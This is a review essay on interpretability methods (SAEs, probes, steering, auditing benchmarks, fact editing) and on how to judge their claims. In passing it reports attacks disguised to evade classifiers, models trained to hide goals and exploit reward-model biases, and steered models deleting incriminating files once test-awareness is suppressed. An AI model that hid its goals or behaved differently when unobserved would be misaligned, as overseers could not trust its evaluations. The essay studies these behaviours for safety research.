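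Neither study compared SAEs with a language model that reads the text. Both compared only classifiers that use activations, and they tested only one use of SAEs, building a classifier from a few latents. Kantamneni and colleagues say that even the model's true concepts might give only a mild advantage on such tasks. Within those limits the evidence is strong, because the larger study covers many tasks and conditions, its authors repeated the core results on a second model, and they wanted SAEs to outperform the other methods.

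### When the probe is the tool

Ordinary probes were the baseline in these two studies. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) instead tested them as a tool for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The baseline was a Gemini model prompted to classify the request.

The researchers combined the errors on nine test sets into one score. They weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks because nearly all real requests are harmless. In one group of attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten the requests as stories to disguise them.

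| Classifier | Overall error | False alarms on ordinary short prompts | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 2.04% | 0.3% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt | 2.21% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 33.9% |
| Best new probe | 2.50% | 0.5% | 1.7% | 23.0% |
| Probe selected for further tests | 2.64% | 0.7% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a prompt | 3.71% | 0.7% | 55.4% | 41.8% |
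| Plain linear probe | 6.18% | 1.05% | 99.1% | 47.6% |

In Kramár and colleagues' results, the language models Flash and Pro had the lowest overall errors, and the best probes came close. These results don't support one statement in the paper, that a probe outperformed all the language models. Less tuning doesn't explain the probes' slightly higher errors, since the researchers trained each probe from 100 random starting points and set its threshold to suit their measure of error, while they tried nine prompts for the language models.

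The advantage of the probes is that they cost more than 10,000 times less. If a probe classifies the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to a language model, the combination makes fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. So a tool that is slightly less accurate than the alternative can still be the right one to use, and the best system may combine the two.

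A plain linear probe was almost perfect in Google DeepMind's 2025 test, but in this study it missed nearly every attack in a long prompt. The probe averages its score over all the tokens. The long harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, and in a prompt of that length, a 100-token request makes up only about 1/9,000 of the score. The new designs instead base their score on the most suspicious token or short passage. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, with an overall error of 2.38%, but it cost 22 times as much. A result from one study of probes may therefore not hold for other kinds of probe or other prompt lengths.

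This work informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini, so it meets Marks's in-the-wild standard better than anything else in this area. Its main results cover only cyberattacks, and the researchers say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

The success of Google's probes may not count as a success for interpretability. Marks argues that a probe is not an interpretability technique if people use it only as a classifier and never examine the direction it has learned. By that definition, Google's probes are standard machine learning applied to activations. This distinction matters for judging the field, though not for catching cyberattacks, so a paper that claims a tool is useful should name the technique that performed best and not just credit "interpretability".

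### Steering: the AxBench results

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on the task of making a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated instructions. The comparison used Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with two layers in each model and 500 concepts for each layer. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE latents, so each concept had a latent that supposedly matched it. Methods that learn from examples got 144 per concept, half with the concept and half without.

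A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these three ratings:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{concept}} + \frac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \frac{1}{\text{fluency}}}.$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the score zero, so a method can't score well by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best one on half of the instructions, and reported its score on the other half. They also tested how well most of the methods could detect the concepts in text.

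| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that edits activations) | 0.741 | not tested |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | 0.676 | not tested |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with few parameters) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (the researchers' new steering method) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its published description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
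| SAE latent, chosen with the training examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

Difference in means is one of the simplest steering methods. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as the steering direction. It beat SAEs at both tasks, and prompting beat every other method at steering.

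These scores show that how good a method looks depends on what it is compared with. ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as difference in means, and a paper that compared it only with other steering vectors and SAEs could have presented it as a breakthrough. SAEs also steered better than linear probes and three other interpretability methods that the researchers tried, so SAEs could have ranked first in a paper that compared them only with those methods.

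The gap between ReFT-r1 and prompting also depended on the model. At one layer of the smaller model, ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 and prompting scored 0.698. On the larger model, prompting's scores rose to about 1.07, while ReFT-r1's best was 0.630. This is a bad sign for steering vectors on this task because larger models tend to follow instructions better. However, two model sizes from one family aren't enough to establish a trend.

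On detection, three methods that use activations scored slightly higher than prompting, but counting words scored 0.914. A language model had written the positive examples to include the concept, so their wording made them easy to identify. Differences of one or two hundredths on such an easy test are weak evidence about how the methods would compare on real text.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs scored low partly because many of the published descriptions of SAE latents were poor. When they used the training examples to find a better latent for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering didn't improve. A latent that is active on texts about a concept therefore doesn't necessarily make the model write about that concept.

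Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report in *Steering LLMs?* that better selection can also improve steering. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic, such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for latents in Gemma-2-9B that were active on posts with the tag and not on others. They kept only latents that also seemed likely to affect the model's output, then took the 50 best matches. On AxBench's scoring system, these latents came close to the LoRA result but remained behind prompting. They tuned the procedure on one layer and seven of the sites, and kept another layer and four sites for testing.

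Jørgensen and Hansen say themselves that this is a partial rebuttal. AxBench gave every method a fixed list of concepts, while they kept the concepts for which their SAE had a suitable latent. Their result shows that some latents steer well and that labelled data can identify them. But anyone with labelled data could also fine-tune the model, so the procedure loses part of the appeal of SAEs, which was that they need no labels.

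Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train models to follow instructions. That would be a reason to exclude prompting from a test of which activations matter, but not from a comparison of tools, because people who want a model to mention baseball can ask it to. A tool comparison can leave out prompting only where instructions can't accomplish the task, as when Anthropic steered a model that could tell it was being tested.

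AxBench covers a narrow task, inserting a topic into answers from two small models. Its results are strong evidence against using steering vectors for that purpose. They provide much less evidence about suppressing a behaviour that a model hides, or about models that resist instructions.

### Auditing: finding what nobody has named

Detection and steering start from a concept that somebody has already named, but many defenders of SAEs think SAEs are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses that nobody had considered. One participant in the 2025 exchange between Marks and Google DeepMind compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which are useful for a first look at unfamiliar data. The participant added that once people have a hypothesis, a method that learns from labelled examples will probably do better. Auditing is fairer than detection or steering as a test of whether SAEs can suggest new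 hypotheses, because the auditors don't know what they are looking for.

In an auditing game that Marks and his colleagues published in 2025, four teams tried to discover a model's hidden goal, which was to exploit the biases of reward models. Reward models grade a model's answers during training. The model put chocolate in recipes, for instance, because it had learned that reward models scored such recipes higher. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the goal, using SAEs, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed.

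The successful teams had two advantages over the fourth, and the game didn't test them separately, so it doesn't establish that interpretability caused their success. A later comparison suggests that the training data mattered a lot. Marks reports that semantic search, which finds documents by meaning without using the model's internals, was a good baseline. He concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised, and he lowered his estimate of the whole field's importance, not just that of SAEs. With only four teams, differences in skill or luck could also have affected the outcome.

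Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons repeatable with *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country. They trained the models not to confess when asked directly, because otherwise asking, the simplest baseline, would solve the task. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the investigated model, and needed no access to its internals.

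Models that had learned the hidden behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against confession made audits harder. A tool's score therefore depends partly on how the benchmark's models were trained. Nobody knows which of these training methods, if any, produces behaviour like that of a model that has acquired a goal by accident.

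The benchmark *Pando* was partly a response to unequal conditions in AuditBench. Its developers point out that AuditBench gave a high budget to Petri, an automated auditor that tests models in simulated conversations, while the SAE tool covered only a fixed set of 50 prompts. The SAE might have done better with prompts chosen during the investigation. In *Pando*, every method gets the same inputs, and the interpretability methods add their own information to them.

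*Pando* also varies whether the model's own explanations can be trusted. Some models learned to give a true reason for their yes-or-no answers, some gave no reason, and some gave a false one. This control is useful because an auditor who can read a true explanation has little need to look inside the model. A benchmark with equal inputs tests whether the internals add information, while one with a free choice of inputs is closer to a company's real audit. A company choosing a tool should care more about the second kind, provided each tool gets a comparable budget.

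### Did researchers choose the wrong tasks?

The main objection to the negative results is that there was little reason to expect interpretability methods to outperform simpler ones on these tasks. Marks raised this objection to the probing experiments. He thought they tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and that the arguments for expecting this were somewhat weak to begin with. He would have preferred an experiment in which people read the descriptions of the latents and decide which ones the classifier may use.

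Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar on a small scale. For three tasks with unfamiliar test data, they had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were, and dropped the less relevant ones. This raised the AUROC on two of the tasks, by 0.02 and 0.05, much less than SAE probes had lost on unfamiliar data. Three tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result gives only modest support to Marks's preferred experiment.

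The Google DeepMind researcher who replied to Marks said that the team had other reasons for changing direction besides the probing result. SAEs had also failed at other tasks, such as removing dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers had found technical flaws in them, and the few successes seemed niche or contrived. The researcher argued that it should not be so hard to find a use for SAEs if they were as good as people had hoped, but agreed that the choice of tasks could be much better and asked for suggestions.

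Both sides have a point, but the reply is stronger on whether SAEs are useful tools. Smith and colleagues chose their task because they expected SAEs to have an advantage on it, so they were testing their own reason for building SAEs. Like Marks, they came to doubt that even a perfect SAE should have won, but that doesn't help anyone who wanted to detect harmful requests with an SAE.

A reader of their post argued that an SAE could describe the model correctly and still lose to a probe trained on human labels. This could happen if the SAE found the model's own concept of "harmful intent", and that concept matched the human one only 98% of the time. The reader suggested predicting the model's behavior instead, such as whether it will refuse a request, where knowing the model's own concept should help.

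Marks advises looking for problems where people can't use the standard approach of collecting data, judging the model's behaviour and training on those judgements. People may be unable to judge the behaviour if, for example, a model writes code that cheats on its tests too subtly for a reviewer to notice, even though the model itself represents that it is cheating. Suitable data can also be hard to get. If every X-ray of a patient with pneumonia comes from one hospital and every healthy X-ray from another, a classifier may learn to recognise the hospital, and fixing the dataset by moving sick patients between hospitals would be expensive and possibly dangerous. In the most extreme case, two models behave identically on every input anyone can devise, but one would misbehave given the opportunity.

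One commenter doubted that such problems would often arise in practice if people put as much work into creating the missing data as into interpretability. The comment applies the no-holds-barred standard, and its demand is reasonable. Marks himself says that outside research, people should usually try to get better data first. A paper about pneumonia and hospitals should therefore estimate what the missing X-rays would cost and include buying them as a baseline.

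Success on a task chosen to suit a method is also limited evidence, because the method may not do as well on tasks that weren't chosen for it. Smith and colleagues compare their position to having a hammer and looking for a nail. A single failure is hard to interpret too, since it may only mean that the task was a bad fit. As with tests of a description, researchers who search for a suitable task should report the ones they tried and rejected.

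## Why passing one test does not mean passing the other

Several experiments have tested whether correct descriptions of a network lead to better tools, and whether successful tools come from correct descriptions. One kind of success often occurred without the other, so one test is not enough for both kinds of claim.

### Finding a fact and changing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it makes sense to edit a fact at the place where a language model stores it. For example, someone who wants a model to stop saying that the Space Needle is in Seattle might find where the model stores this fact and edit it there.

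They located facts by *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. A researcher adds noise to the words "Space Needle", which in one example cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92% to 0.1%. The researcher then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the lost probability returns:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}.$$

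The study traced 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. A tracing value near 1 means that the traced layers carry enough information to recover the answer. The study also tried editing each fact at nine different layers, mainly using ROME, which rewrites weights in a single MLP layer to make the model give a chosen false answer.

Edits did not work better in layers with larger tracing effects, so tracing was a poor guide to where to edit. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

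These two figures are weaker evidence than they look. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so the 94.7% probably reflects little more than the failure of edits at the last layer. That left almost no variance for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points, though there was much more left to explain.

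None of this refutes the tracing results. Hase and colleagues conclude that where the model carries information, which tracing examines, is a separate question from where an edit has the most effect. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Similarly, a shop may keep its prices in a database, but editing the web page can change the price customers see.

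Later work found descriptions more useful when the goal was to remove knowledge permanently. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, confirmed that editing the components identified by causal tracing and similar methods is often no better than updating the whole model. They then tried a more detailed account, in which certain MLP layers look up facts about a person and later components extract the fact that answers the question. To find the lookup layers for athletes' sports, they trained probes throughout the network and chose the layers where probe accuracy rose sharply.

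Edits to the lookup layers lasted better than the other edits. The old answer was less likely to return when the researchers asked a multiple-choice question, or when they retrained the model on half of the edited facts and tested it on the other half. Editing the same number of randomly chosen weights did not work as well, so the description seems to have helped.

Nobody knows for certain where a fact is stored in an ordinary model, so *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) trained personal details of invented people into weights selected at random beforehand. It then tested whether unlearning methods, which are meant to remove knowledge from a model, changed the right weights. The best existing method suppressed email addresses almost as well as a method that had been given the locations of the correct weights. But on a location scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it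 scored only 0.515, while the method given the locations scored 0.915.

After further training on other people's data, the models gave away some of the suppressed email addresses. The method that used the location led to the fewest leaks, although the two methods did equally well for numerical details such as phone numbers. Testing the models' answers right after unlearning would have missed the difference for email addresses. Hase and colleagues also found that tracing did not help erase facts, but they judged success by the model's immediate output, which may explain part of the disagreement.

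The models in *LACUNA* are artificial, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not keep a memory in particular weights at all. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) provides some other evidence that internal structure affects unlearning. With the data and algorithms held fixed, it finds that unlearning does less damage to other knowledge in models that mix their knowledge together less. So Hase and colleagues' result is good evidence that a description can be right and still not help with a particular task, but it does not show that descriptions never help with editing.

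### Steering with little understanding

Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the best example of the opposite case, in which a method was useful although its developers understood little of what was happening in the model. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the main test used 100 invented situations in which the model could do something unethical. In one, the model plays an assistant that has leaked a company's techniques to students and could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Without steering, the model misbehaved in none of the 100 situations, but in more than 80 it said that it seemed to be in a test.

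The researchers made one steering vector from a pair of sentences, one describing the assistant as being tested in a simulated conversation and the other describing it as having a conversation with a user. They recorded the model's activations at the end of each sentence, took the difference, and steered the model away from this direction during the test. They also tried three other pairs and a number of SAE latents. Every vector made the model mention testing less, and some made it misbehave. With the vector from the first pair, for example, the model did its routine work and then deleted the incriminating files.

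| Test | Mentions of testing, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented ethical situations | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% with the most effective vectors, 0–5% with most |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Google DeepMind says the best result came from a vector made from a single pair of prompts. SAEs did no better, although the team says that when it was working on them, it would have expected them to make this kind of steering easier. The team also says it can't think of another method that it would expect to do better here, but that is weaker support than beating other methods in a comparison.

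### What the 8% means

The 8% figure is useful for deciding whether to release a model only if it is evidence of how the model would act when it doesn't suspect a test. That depends on the descriptive claim that the vector represents awareness of being evaluated and not misalignment itself.

To test whether any steering this strong would make the model misbehave, Anthropic steered with ten random SAE latents at the same strength as a control, and the model took no misaligned actions. It is harder to rule out that the chosen vectors mix evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour. If a vector were the average of a direction for each, subtracting it would remove some of both. The model would then misbehave because steering had weakened its ethics, and the 8% would not be evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

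Anthropic says it can't definitively rule this out, but considers it less likely because the pairs of sentences don't mention good or bad behaviour and the texts that activate the latents don't seem to be about ethics. In the financial-crimes test, the model rarely mentioned testing, and steering never made it misbehave. This offers some further support, since a vector that removed ethical restraint might have had some effect, but the test may be too easy to pass.

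The researchers also looked at an earlier version of the model without steering it. Among answers that didn't mention testing, the activity of the evaluation-related latents predicted which would be misaligned only slightly better than chance. This is weak evidence, but it bears directly on what the latents do in normal operation, when steering isn't pushing the model into an unusual state.

Eight misaligned actions in 100 trials give a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%, without adjusting for the choice of the highest of several results. Anthropic also informally tuned the steering strength to get large observable effects without making the model incoherent, which may have raised the figure. Anthropic's conclusion that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests seems reasonable, but the evidence falls well short of showing that the model's true rate of misbehaviour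 is 8%.

The random control became more important when Anthropic repeated the work on Claude Opus 4.5. In automated audits of that model, steering against evaluation awareness modestly increased misalignment, but steering with random latents had a similar but weaker effect. On tests of flattery and of cooperation with deceiving users, random vectors sometimes changed the scores as much as the chosen ones did, and some of the chosen vectors made the model behave better. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness had a noticeably weaker influence on Opus 4.5. A team that tested only the chosen vectors could easily have overestimated that influence.

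### What a successful intervention leaves open

Joshi and colleagues use steering as an example of how people claim more than their evidence supports. If adding a vector reliably makes a model more polite, the experiment shows only that people can use the vector to control politeness. People tend to conclude that the model represents politeness with that vector, but the vector may mix several concepts, other vectors may work equally well, or the effect may depend on a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use. Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that the vector works on different kinds of data, has specific effects, and ideally combines with the model's other computations as an internal variable should.

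Researchers trained probes on the 1,024 attention heads of a language model, picked the 16 heads whose probes best distinguished true answers from false ones, and made the model more truthful by shifting those heads' activations. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) compared these heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads. The chosen heads did far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), so the claim that they encode truthfulness apparently passed a null control.

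But the researchers had calculated each head's shift from the same activations they used to choose the heads, which put the random heads at a disadvantage. When Wang and Veitch instead trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five were each enough alone, though none of the five had high probe accuracy, so no single head can be the unique location of truthfulness. A null control can therefore mislead if its intervention is worse than the one used to support the claim it is meant to check, just as an untuned baseline can make a tool look good.

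Researchers disagree about how far a related problem extends. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) studied patches that replace only the part of an activation lying along certain directions, called a subspace. They found that such a patch can activate a normally dormant pathway, making the model behave as if a feature had changed.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $(a, b)$. The first is 1 when a feature is present and −1 when it is absent, but later layers ignore it. Later layers do respond to $b$, but $b$ is 0 on every normal input. A researcher takes $x = (1, 0)$ and patches in the value of $x' = (-1, 0)$ along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

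$$x + \big((x' - x) \cdot v\big)\,v = (1, 0) - (1, 1) = (0, -1).$$

Now $b$ is −1, so the output changes. Patching either coordinate alone would have left the output unchanged, because one doesn't affect it and the other is the same for both inputs. The researcher has found a way to control the output that the model never uses on normal inputs.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this definition of an illusion is too broad. They show that it also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations, so a test based on it can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would want to keep. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. The definition's breadth is a serious objection to using it as a filter, but in the example, a changed output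 still doesn't establish that the model normally works that way. Makelov and colleagues don't reject subspace patching, and ask what additional evidence would make it convincing.

One part of an SAE determines when a latent is active, and a separate direction determines what the latent adds to the activation. A latent that detects a concept well may therefore steer the model poorly. Arad and colleagues reported in 2025 that the latents that detect a concept often differ from those that steer the model towards it. The AxBench comparison fits this, since choosing latents with labelled examples greatly improved detection without improving steering.

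### Do the two tests meet at generalisation?

The best argument for recombining the two tests is that a method that works now may fail under new conditions. Joshi and colleagues accept that probes and steering vectors can work without any guarantee about what they pick out, but point out that both can become unreliable on unfamiliar data and that edits can fail when someone rephrases the question. They therefore object to judging methods only by proxy tasks, which are tasks on today's models that stand in for goals nobody can test yet. Success on a proxy task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out explanations on which the method would pass now and fail later. This is a requirement for identification, which belongs to the descriptive standard.

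An example from Google DeepMind supports these critics of its approach. A lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, could score very well on a benchmark and still miss real strategic deception. To tell whether a detector has this flaw, researchers need to learn something about what it responds to.

They may not need to learn much if they can test the new conditions directly. Suppose a monitor works on 20 test sets drawn at random from the kinds of data it will encounter. With 95% confidence, it will then fail on at most

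$$1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 14\%$$

of further sets from the same source. More test sets would lower this limit, even if nobody ever found out how the monitor works. The calculation is no help with models that don't exist yet, or with situations in which a model is sure that nobody is testing it, because nobody can draw a sample of those. A claim that a tool will work there needs some other support.

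The evidence that descriptions provide this support is mixed, since probes built from readable SAE latents mostly did no better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to a failure of identification, because the training data didn't determine which features should carry over. They may be right, but if every tool that fails on new data counts as unidentified, no failure could count against their argument. Cases where a better description made a tool last longer, such as Guo and colleagues' edits to the lookup layers, are more persuasive. *LACUNA* is weaker support, since the experimenters knew the location only because they had chosen it.

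Descriptions don't automatically carry over to new models. Even with a perfect account of evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic wouldn't have known how much it mattered in Opus 4.5, where the effect was weaker. By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. The company has to re-establish what a steering vector means for each new model.

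The argument from generalisation is therefore right about some tool claims, but none of them requires a full description. Joshi and colleagues themselves suggest that tasks differ in how precisely researchers must identify a model's concepts, with classification needing the least precision, steering more, and editing individual facts the most. A claim about untested conditions needs evidence for the specific assumption it depends on. For steering against evaluation awareness, the assumption is that the vector removes the model's suspicion that it is being tested without changing its ethics. Researchers can test that assumption without finding the circuits for suspicion or ethics.

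## Sorting the claims in a paper that makes both kinds

A paper can describe a circuit correctly but be wrong about what the circuit is good for, or present a useful tool with a wrong description of how it works, so a paper that makes both kinds of claim needs more than one verdict. The published schemes mostly judge larger units than single claims. Google DeepMind asks what a project's main contribution is, and Orgad and colleagues place whole works on their scales. That makes sense for deciding what to work on, but a reader deciding what to believe has to judge each claim separately.

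### The procedure

The procedure below is this report's own synthesis. No published source sets it out.

1. List the claims in the title, abstract and conclusion, since those are the ones most people read and repeat.
2. Ask of each claim what would make it false.
3. If the answer is "the network works differently", apply the descriptive standard: an intervention, a null control and a check on a rival explanation. If the answer is "something cheaper does it as well", apply the tool standard, which is a fair comparison with the best simpler method.
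4. If both answers fit, split the sentence until each part has only one.
5. Give each claim its own verdict, and don't average them.

Deciding what would make a claim false takes some judgement. "Our method stops a classifier from relying on gender" is literally true even if a simpler method does the same. But researchers usually put such a sentence in an abstract as a reason to use the method, so it is best read as "our method is a good way to do this". If researchers mean only that their method has an effect, they can say so, and then a comparison with the unmodified model is enough.

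A sentence that makes both kinds of claim can also contain a third that is easy to miss. An invented example is "Because our probe reads the model's own concept of truth, it catches more lies." The three claims are that the probe reads the model's concept of truth, that it catches more lies than the alternatives, and that the first explains the second. The third claim needs its own test, such as a comparison with a similar probe that reads something else.

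### Sparse feature circuits

Marks's work on gender and professions comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which makes both kinds of claim and suits the procedure well. Its circuits are made of SAE latents instead of attention heads or neurons. The paper lists three contributions: a way to find such circuits, a technique called SHIFT that removes an unwanted cue from a classifier, and an automatic pipeline that finds circuits for thousands of behaviours.

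They worked with Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and treated each latent as if it were a component of the model. SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, so they treated the leftover error as a component too. To find out how much a component $a$ matters to a measure $m$, such as the model's preference for "is" over "are", a researcher can patch in the component's value from a second input:

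$$\text{effect} = m(x \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x).$$

Doing this separately for every latent would take far too long. Marks and colleagues instead estimated all the effects together from the gradient, which measures how fast $m$ changes as $a$ changes:

$$\text{effect} \approx \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a).$$

They kept the components with large estimated effects, after refining the estimate by averaging the gradient over several points between the two values.

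The claims about these circuits are descriptive. Fewer than 100 components reproduced most of the model's behaviour on four kinds of sentence in which a verb has to agree with its subject, and ablating just a few of the components destroyed that behaviour. Both results support the claims, and both came from sentences the researchers hadn't used to find the circuits. The main weakness is that some components are SAE errors, which nobody can interpret. When the researchers removed the errors from the model's main stream of activations, performance fell severely.

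They also reported that about 1,500 neurons were needed to reproduce even half of the behaviour. This comparison with latent circuits has held up less well, since Arora and colleagues later found neuron circuits that were about as small. The claim is descriptive, so new evidence about how a network works is the right kind of reason to lower the verdict on it.

A case study makes a stronger claim than the general results do. It covers sentences that start like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must match "athlete", not "managers". According to the researchers, the model detects whether the subject is singular or plural, then one pathway promotes matching verbs everywhere while another carries the information to the end of the clause. To keep the labelling manageable, they used a circuit of only 86 components, which had a faithfulness of 0.21. The two pathways may well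 be real, but they account for about a fifth of the behaviour, so the case study explains only part of how Pythia-70M handles these sentences.

### What SHIFT was for, and what beat it

SHIFT is a tool, and its task is defined without reference to interpretability. The task starts with a classifier meant to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so the classifier can succeed by learning gender. The goal is to make it work on a balanced set, with men and women in both professions, without any labelled data that separates gender from profession.

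Marks and colleagues found the classifier's circuit of 67 latents and looked at the texts on which each latent was active. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession and ablated them. An optional last step is to retrain the final classifier on the same biased data. Their main baseline was a concept bottleneck, a classifier whose only inputs are measures of how closely a biography's activations resemble those of 20 words such as "hospital" and "dissertation".

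| Method | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender (50% is ideal) | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Ablating 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Ablating 55 latents chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
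| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

On these numbers, SHIFT clearly beat the concept bottleneck, and with retraining it almost matched a classifier trained on balanced data. In 2024 a reader could reasonably have concluded that it was the best method available under the task's restrictions.

But Marks later learned that deleting the gendered words works about as well, which lowers the verdict on SHIFT as a tool from "better than the alternatives" to "about as good as a method that needs no SAE". Deletion might fail on other tasks, where no short list of words captures the cue, but Marks answered that SHIFT might fail on those tasks too. He rightly wants someone to find a task where deletion fails and SHIFT succeeds.

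The success of word deletion does not weaken the evidence for the circuits. The agreement circuits have nothing to do with biographies. Even within the classifier, the claim that the 55 latents carried most of the gender information it relied on is as well supported as before. Ablating them cut the accuracy on gender from 87.4% to 54.0%, and ablating 55 latents chosen with the help of gender labels did no better. The success of word deletion is also consistent with the paper's description of the circuit. Marks and colleagues had noted that many of its latents simply detect gendered pronouns and names. If that is correct, deleting those words should remove most of the gender cue. A careful reader could have used this description to predict the baseline that undercut the tool.

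However, Marks and colleagues say that circuits are hard to evaluate without practical tasks, and they cite SHIFT as their quantitative evidence that circuits are useful. Readers who believed in the circuits mainly because SHIFT outperformed its baselines should now be somewhat less confident, but those who were persuaded by the ablations have no reason to change their minds.

The paper's introduction makes a separate claim that SHIFT works even if nobody knows in advance what the unwanted cue is. Word deletion doesn't refute this claim, because a person has to know that gender is the problem before deleting gendered words. But the experiment didn't test it either, because the people who judged the latents had put the gender cue into the data themselves. A test would use judges who don't know the cue and compare them with people who only read 20 of the biographies. I expect most readers would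 quickly notice that all the nurses are women.

The choice of baseline also matters for later work. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reuses the biography task and the concept bottleneck, and reports that a more specialised kind of SAE raises SHIFT's accuracy on profession by a further 1.7%. This is evidence that one SAE suits SHIFT better than another, but it gives practitioners no reason to use either until SHIFT outperforms deleting the words.

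| Claim in *Sparse Feature Circuits* | What would make it false | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Small sets of latents and errors produce most of the agreement behaviour | The behaviour survives without them, or needs much more | Well supported |
| Circuits of neurons have to be far larger | A compact circuit of neurons | Weakened by Arora and colleagues |
| Pythia-70M handles relative clauses by two pathways | A different mechanism does most of the work | Supported for about a fifth of the behaviour |
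| SHIFT is a good way to remove a known cue | Something cheaper does it as well | It works, but so does deleting words |
| SHIFT can remove a cue that nobody has identified | People miss the cue, or find it as easily without SHIFT | Untested |
| The automatic pipeline finds circuits worth studying | A simpler search finds as many | Untested; the researchers call evaluation an open problem |

### Latents for names a model knows

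Some papers read as pure description, and the tool claims only appear when someone lists the sentences. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, present a finding about hallucination. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. For each SAE latent, they then calculated a separation score,

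$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}},$$

where each $f$ is the share of those entities on which the latent is active. They looked for latents that scored well on all four kinds of entity, and found one that is active on names the model knows and another, using the reversed score, that is active on names it doesn't.

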